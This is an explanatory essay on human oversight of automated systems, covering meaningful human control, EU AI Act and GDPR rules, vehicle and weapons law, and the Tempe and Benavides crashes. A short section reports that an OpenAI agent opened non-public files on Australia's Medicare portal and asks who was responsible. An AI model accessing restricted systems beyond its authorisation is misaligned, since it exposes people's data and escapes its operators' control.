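Suppose the delivery robot has learned to stop only for things shaped like a standing adult. Its deployers want it to stop for everyone, including a child crouching to pick up a ball. The robot's behaviour follows their reasons closely enough on a street where only adults walk, but not outside a school. The developer could improve the detector, or the deployer could keep the robot away from schools, since changing where the robot operates can also satisfy the tracking condition.

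The tracing condition requires at least one person who both understands the robot's limits and accepts responsibility for what it does. The robot's engineers may know about the problem with crouching children but assume that the deployer will choose safe streets. The fleet manager may accept responsibility for the routes but believe that the robot stops for everyone. In that case nobody meets the condition. The engineers could fix this by briefly explaining the problem to the fleet manager.

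Neither condition requires anyone to watch the robot, and adding a supervisor doesn't guarantee that either is met. Meeting both conditions also doesn't make a system good. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack can have meaningful control over it, which is why the commander is guilty.

Critics find meaningful human control too vague to apply. Liu and Xu report that it has no universally accepted definition and that the United States has criticised it as subjective. They consider it more a philosophy of control than a theory that people can act on. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, finds an ambiguity that must be resolved before designers can use the current framework. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concede that the setting determines whose reasons count and how reliably a system must respond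 to them. A resident who wants quiet pavements, a shopkeeper who wants fast deliveries and a parent outside the school could therefore disagree about whether the same delivery robot is under control.

Tracking is also hard to measure, because it concerns what the system would do in situations that may never have occurred. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio link the condition to an established model of control from traffic psychology, to try to make the condition usable for cars that switch between human and automatic driving. A deployer could also run simple checks, such as replacing the standing adult with a crouching child in a simulation, or asking the fleet manager to list the robot's known limits. These checks can reveal a lack of control but can't prove that control is present.

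### Green's objection to oversight rules

Governments often respond to doubts about an algorithm by requiring a person to oversee it. Ben Green (2022) surveyed 41 such policies for government algorithms and found two flaws. People are mostly unable to perform the oversight the policies require. As a result, the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable without fixing them, which gives agencies a false sense of security. Such a policy also helps create a moral crumple zone, because when something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the algorithm can blame the official who was supposed to catch the error.

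Green wants to put the burden of proof on the agency. The agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. The public could then review this justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval. For example, a benefits agency that promised to have caseworkers check every refusal would have to show that they catch enough of the wrong ones, perhaps by planting some wrong refusals among the cases they check.

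This would discourage oversight that exists only on paper, but it has drawbacks. An agency may need to try the algorithm on real cases to get convincing evidence, so the rule would need to allow small trials with reversible decisions. Voters can also approve a system that treats a minority badly. And if the rule requires evidence only for the algorithm, a worse human process, like that of the weaker bail judges, may continue untested.

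### Reasons to keep an imperfect reviewer

Another reason to involve a person, besides catching errors, is that people affected by a decision may want to contest it. Suppose an algorithm refuses someone's benefits because an employer reported the wrong income. The claimant can show a payslip to a caseworker, who can accept it even if nobody planned for that kind of evidence. The caseworker also has an easier task than a reviewer looking for rare faults among thousands of files, because the claimant points to the error. A low catch rate in routine review is therefore a poor argument against appeals.

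Dignity is another reason. *Humans in the Loop*, a set of online notes on the roles people play in automated decisions, describes a human presence that protects someone from being treated as a mere object or "data shadow". A claimant may reasonably want a person to hear their case before they lose their home, even if the outcome is the same. This reason is weak when the decision is trivial, such as which of two robots delivers the groceries.

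A reviewer may also have information that the algorithm lacks. A caseworker who knows that a bus route closed last week can understand why a claimant missed an appointment. Green recognises that this kind of discretion is valuable for individual justice. Discretion can also allow prejudice to influence decisions, so local knowledge justifies letting reviewers add relevant facts, but not trusting every override.

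These benefits depend on a reviewer with enough time to listen and the authority to change the decision. A caseworker who has five minutes for each file, and needs a manager's permission to overrule the algorithm, can do little for a claimant who is right. The deployer would do better to drop the routine sign-off and spend the same hours on proper appeals.

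## How law and courts divide responsibility

Responsibility for the same failure can fall on different parties depending on the kind of law. A regulator can fine a company for a badly designed system before it harms anyone. A civil court can make the company compensate a victim, and a criminal court can convict an individual.

### Oversight duties in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its oversight duties on organisations. Its term for the developer is *provider*. Its main design rules apply to *high-risk* systems, such as programs that sort job applications or decide who gets public benefits.

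Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the amended text, lists what overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
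- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

The provider can build the necessary measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the support they need. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and tell the authorities and the provider or distributor.

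Suppose a company buys a program that ranks job applicants. The provider has explained the program's known errors and included a button for rejecting a ranking. The company gives one recruiter 300 rankings an hour to check, which leaves 12 seconds for each. The provider may have met its duty, but the company has probably not given the recruiter the necessary support. The company would also be in breach if the recruiter needed a manager's permission to reject a ranking and could never get it, because the recruiter would have no real authority.

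Neither article sets a minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch. A deployer could appoint a qualified overseer, document the training and still not know whether that person catches 80% of the errors or 10%. Planting faults would be one way to find out, but the text doesn't mention such tests.

The duty on automation bias is also weak. Article 14 only requires providers to make awareness of the bias possible, and earlier research found that training and instructions don't prevent the bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the law's focus on providers because design and context both cause the bias. A provider can warn recruiters about overreliance but can't reduce their workload, because only the deployer controls it.

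The law is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. The same blurred photograph could still mislead both. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for police, migration, border control and asylum uses, where a false match can lead to someone losing their liberty.

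None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports that an amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before the rules for many of these systems were due to start. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as the recruitment program, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), the delay gives the EU's standards body time to publish technical standards, and providers that follow them will be presumed to comply.

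Once the duties apply, a provider or deployer that breaches them can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The recruiter has no duties of their own under Articles 14 and 26. A rejected applicant doesn't receive the fine and has to seek compensation under other laws. One of these is the EU's revised product liability directive, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It lets people claim for certain kinds of harm, such as injury, without proving that the developer was negligent.

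### When human review counts under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

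Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company could try to avoid it by paying a reviewer to click "approve".

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision when a lender draws strongly on that score to decide whether to grant a loan. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. But a German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

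The court's reasoning was partly practical. If only the bank's refusal counted, the credit agency would escape the rules, and the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated. As Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, the credit agency must now comply, as well as the lender. A developer that supplies scores can't assume that a person at the end of the process will take over its legal responsibility.

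The judgment doesn't specify how carefully a reviewer must work. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal came closer to addressing this in April 2023, in a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that Uber claimed staff in Kraków had investigated each case by hand. The court found nothing to show that this was much more than "a purely symbolic act". Uber gave no examples or figures for cases in which staff contacted a driver after the first warning and then decided whether to make the block permanent.

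The decisions therefore counted as solely automated, which overturned a lower court's finding, according to Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers. The law firm BDK Advokati takes the case to mean that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. European data protection authorities had given similar guidance in 2018. The ruling is persuasive, but as a national judgment it doesn't bind courts in other EU countries.

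To meet this test, the reviewer must have been able to change the outcome and must have really considered the case. That is a sensible minimum, but a reviewer can meet it and still be bad at the job. The bail judges who did worse than an algorithm had full authority to override it and plainly did so. A company that responds to the Uber case by recording how often staff overturn decisions will have better evidence for a court, but still won't know whether staff were right to overturn them.

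People also need to know enough about a decision to challenge it. According to Mondaq's *Signposts from Luxembourg*, the CJEU ruled in February 2025 that a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person affected can understand which of their data it used and how. The case concerned the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

Article 22 may still change. The European Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR, including changes to the structure of Article 22. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, reports that an early draft from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, dropped those changes. The Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreed position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* explains that this position now goes into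 negotiations with the other EU institutions, so the current wording continues to apply.

### Who counts as the driver

Road vehicles largely fall outside Articles 14 and 26 because the EU regulates them through separate vehicle legislation. Traffic law poses a separate problem because it was written for a driver who sits in the car and controls it.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates the legal role of *user-in-charge*, someone in a position to drive a car that the government has authorised to drive itself. While the self-driving feature is on, the user-in-charge is generally not guilty of an offence that arises from how the car drives, such as speeding. Responsibility for the driving passes to an *authorised self-driving entity*, usually the manufacturer or software developer. Regulators can fine this entity or withdraw its authorisation. The user-in-charge keeps other duties,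 such as making sure the car is insured.

The protection ends if the car asks the person to take over and the time allowed runs out. The Act requires this period to be long enough for the person to prepare, and the car must be able to deal safely with a person who doesn't respond. These conditions matter because some drivers take far longer than average to regain control, and a fixed deadline without a safe fallback would put the blame back on them.

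If nobody in the car has to take over, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. Here "operator" means a company, not the individual remote assistant. The Act also creates offences for companies that withhold safety information from regulators or give them false safety information. The government plans to bring the full system into effect in the second half of 2027, so courts have not yet tested this division of responsibility.

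Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a *technical supervisor*, a natural person who can switch off a vehicle's automated driving from outside and approve manoeuvres the vehicle proposes. For example, if a driverless shuttle stops behind a broken-down lorry and proposes crossing a solid white line to get past, the supervisor assesses the proposal and either approves it or leaves the shuttle where it is. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the road continuously, and the vehicle must be able to reach a safe state by itself.

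The vehicle's keeper, usually the company that runs the service, must make sure someone performs this role. The keeper is also strictly liable for injuries the vehicle causes, up to a legal limit and with narrow exceptions, so a victim doesn't have to prove that the supervisor was careless. A negligent supervisor can still face a claim, but the keeper's insurance must cover the supervisor too. This is better than leaving an employee to pay for an accident involving a vehicle they saw only through its cameras.

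US states set their own rules on who is responsible. Texas treats the owner of an automated driving system as the vehicle's operator under traffic law, even if nobody is inside. Under that rule, the remote assistant who gave a Waymo in Austin the wrong answer about a school bus was not the vehicle's operator.

California's 2018 rules for testing driverless cars required manufacturers to train their remote operators, who had to hold the right class of driving licence. Since July 2026, a separate state law has let police issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. Previously, an officer who stopped an empty car had nobody to ticket. The notice gives the state's motor vehicle department a record to act on, but isn't itself a fine.

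| Law | Position of the individual operator | Who carries the main burden |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Must have competence, training, authority and support | Provider for design, deployer for use |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Must have a real influence on the decision if it is not to count as solely automated | The organisation that makes the decision or a decisive score |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Protected from most driving offences while the car drives itself | Authorised self-driving entity or licensed operator |
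| German law on autonomous driving | Must assess proposed manoeuvres and switch the system off when necessary | The vehicle's keeper |
| Texas traffic law | Not the legal operator merely because they advise the car | Owner of the automated driving system |

These protections don't cover the driver of a partly automated car, who is still legally the driver. The same is generally true of a safety driver in a test car.

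### Human judgment over weapons

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators of autonomous weapons be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

This wording doesn't require a person to approve each target. The directive covers weapons that select and attack targets without further human action, weapons that a person monitors and can stop, and weapons that attack only targets a person has selected. In a 2018 paper, the US government explained that the appropriate level of human judgment can vary with the weapon, the type of warfare and even between functions of the same weapon. Human judgment can therefore mean a commander's decision about where, when and why to use a weapon, made before it finds a target.

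The directive also requires adequate training and controls that trained operators can readily understand. Three senior officials must approve certain weapons before formal development begins and again before the armed forces can use them. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review if there is an urgent military need.

This puts much of the responsibility on the people who approve the weapon and order its use, which makes sense when an attack happens too fast for an operator to correct it. However, the word "appropriate" lets the department decide how much human judgment is enough. The directive sets no minimum time for an operator to act, so outside critics can't cite one when they think a weapon allows too little.

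The January 2023 revision of the directive was still current policy in spring 2026. Congress has added some outside scrutiny without changing the wording. The defence authorisation law for the 2026 financial year requires the department to notify Congress of any waiver, and an earlier law requires annual reports on lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029. The directive is an internal policy, so commanders and operators are still subject to the law of war.

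### The Tempe collision

Rafaela Vasquez was the only person in an Uber test car on the night of 18 March 2018, when it hit Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. Herzberg died. The NTSB's final report, adopted in November 2019, reconstructed the last few seconds:

| Time relative to impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds before | The car's radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
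| 5.2 to 1.5 seconds before | The classification changed several times, including to "other" and "bicycle" |
| 1.2 seconds before | The software recognised that a collision was imminent, but delayed its response |
| 0.2 seconds before | The car sounded an alert and began to slow |
| 0.02 seconds before | Vasquez took hold of the steering wheel |
| 0.7 seconds after | Vasquez braked |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of Herzberg's earlier movement, so it couldn't predict her path properly. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a marked crossing. Uber had added the one-second delay to prevent violent braking on false alarms. It relied on the safety driver to deal with real emergencies, but the car gave no warning during that second.

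Vasquez's phone was streaming a television programme. The NTSB found that she had looked down for about a third of the trip, and that she looked away from the road from about 6 seconds until about 1 second before the impact. Her lawyers said she had only been listening to the programme and had been checking work messages on another phone.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have avoided the collision or reduced its force. The distances support this. The car was travelling at about 44 mph, or 20 metres per second, and was roughly 110 metres away when its radar detected Herzberg. A driver who took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked hard, at 7 metres per second squared, would have needed about 57 metres to stop, although a person can't see as far as radar on a dark road.

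Uber had made inattention more likely and more dangerous. A few months before the collision, it had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. Cameras recorded the driver, but managers rarely checked the recordings. Uber had also switched off the car's emergency braking. In most of the simulations that Volvo, the car's manufacturer, later ran, this braking would have avoided the collision.

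The NTSB gave Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of drivers and failure to guard against their complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. In March 2019 the prosecutor for Yavapai County, who had taken the case because the local office had a conflict of interest, announced that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of her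 death. Because of the plea and the settlement, no trial court decided how to divide the fault between Vasquez and Uber.

### Benavides v. Tesla

A jury divided the fault in a case about Autopilot, Tesla's system for partly automated driving. George McGee was using it in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019 when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. His Model S went through a junction at about 62 mph, past a stop sign and a flashing red light, and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the parked car, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

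McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which stopped the cruise control from braking. Tesla argued that he alone was responsible. Angulo and the family of Benavides argued that Tesla had oversold Autopilot and let drivers use it on roads it wasn't designed for. McGee testified that he had trusted the technology too much and expected the car to brake for an obstacle.

On 1 August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It valued the harm to the victims at 129 million dollars, and Tesla had to pay only its own share of that amount. The jury also awarded punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter:

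Tesla's total = 0.33 × 129 million + 200 million ≈ 243 million dollars

McGee, the driver, had settled with the victims separately and wasn't a defendant at the trial. The jury could still assign him a share of the fault, and doing so reduced the compensation Tesla owed by about $86 million. But with punitive damages, Tesla owed more than the victims' total compensatory damages, even though the jury found McGee twice as much at fault as Tesla.

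In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Tesla had said after the verdict that it would appeal. The verdict doesn't bind other juries, which might assign a smaller share of the fault to a driver who didn't have a foot on the accelerator. But it shows that a developer can be held liable even when the driver was obviously careless.

### An agent on a Medicare portal

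Software agents can cause harm without anyone in a position like Vasquez's or McGee's. In 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It doesn't follow that an operator could have stopped it. Someone may have told the agent to open the files, given it a harmless task that it carried out in an unexpected way, or started it and left it running.

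Under Australian law, a person commits the offence of unauthorised access to restricted data only if they intended to cause the access and knew they had no authorisation. Someone who deliberately sent an agent into the portal could have committed it, but someone who asked the agent to find published health statistics would not have, and the agent can't be prosecuted.

Other laws apply whether or not anyone intended to break in. Australia's Privacy Act requires the organisations it covers, including government agencies, to take reasonable steps to protect the personal information they hold. If the files contained such information, a regulator could ask whether the portal's security was adequate. It would also want OpenAI to explain what limits it had placed on the agent, whether anyone was watching it and how soon they could have stopped it. Logs would be essential, because no one may have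 seen what happened.

### How the outcomes compare with control

The two road cases are close enough to compare directly:

| | Tempe | Benavides |
|---|---|---|
| What the operator could have done | Watched the road and braked | Watched the road, released the accelerator and braked |
| What the operator couldn't change | The software, the braking delay, the staffing and the disabled emergency brake | Autopilot's design, its marketing and the roads on which it would work |
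| Outcome for the operator | Conviction for endangerment and three years' probation | 67% of the fault, and a separate settlement |
| Outcome for the company | No criminal charge, and a settlement with the family | 33% of the fault and a bill of about 243 million dollars |

Both drivers had real control over where they looked, so neither was merely a moral crumple zone, and Vasquez's conviction is defensible for that reason. The treatment of Uber is harder to reconcile with how much the company controlled. Uber had chosen the car's braking rules and how many people rode in it, and it had recordings that could have revealed a distracted driver.

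The difference comes partly from the kind of court. A criminal court decides whether each defendant is guilty, and if prosecutors find no basis to charge the company, the operator is the only defendant. A civil jury can find that a driver was careless and that the product made carelessness more dangerous, and divide the compensation accordingly, although the case may settle before a jury hears it.

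The newer vehicle laws would not have helped either driver much. The UK's protection applies only after regulators decide that a car can drive itself safely, and Uber's test car and McGee's Tesla both depended on human supervision. People who supervise less capable systems therefore keep most of the legal risk, even though those systems need human intervention most often.
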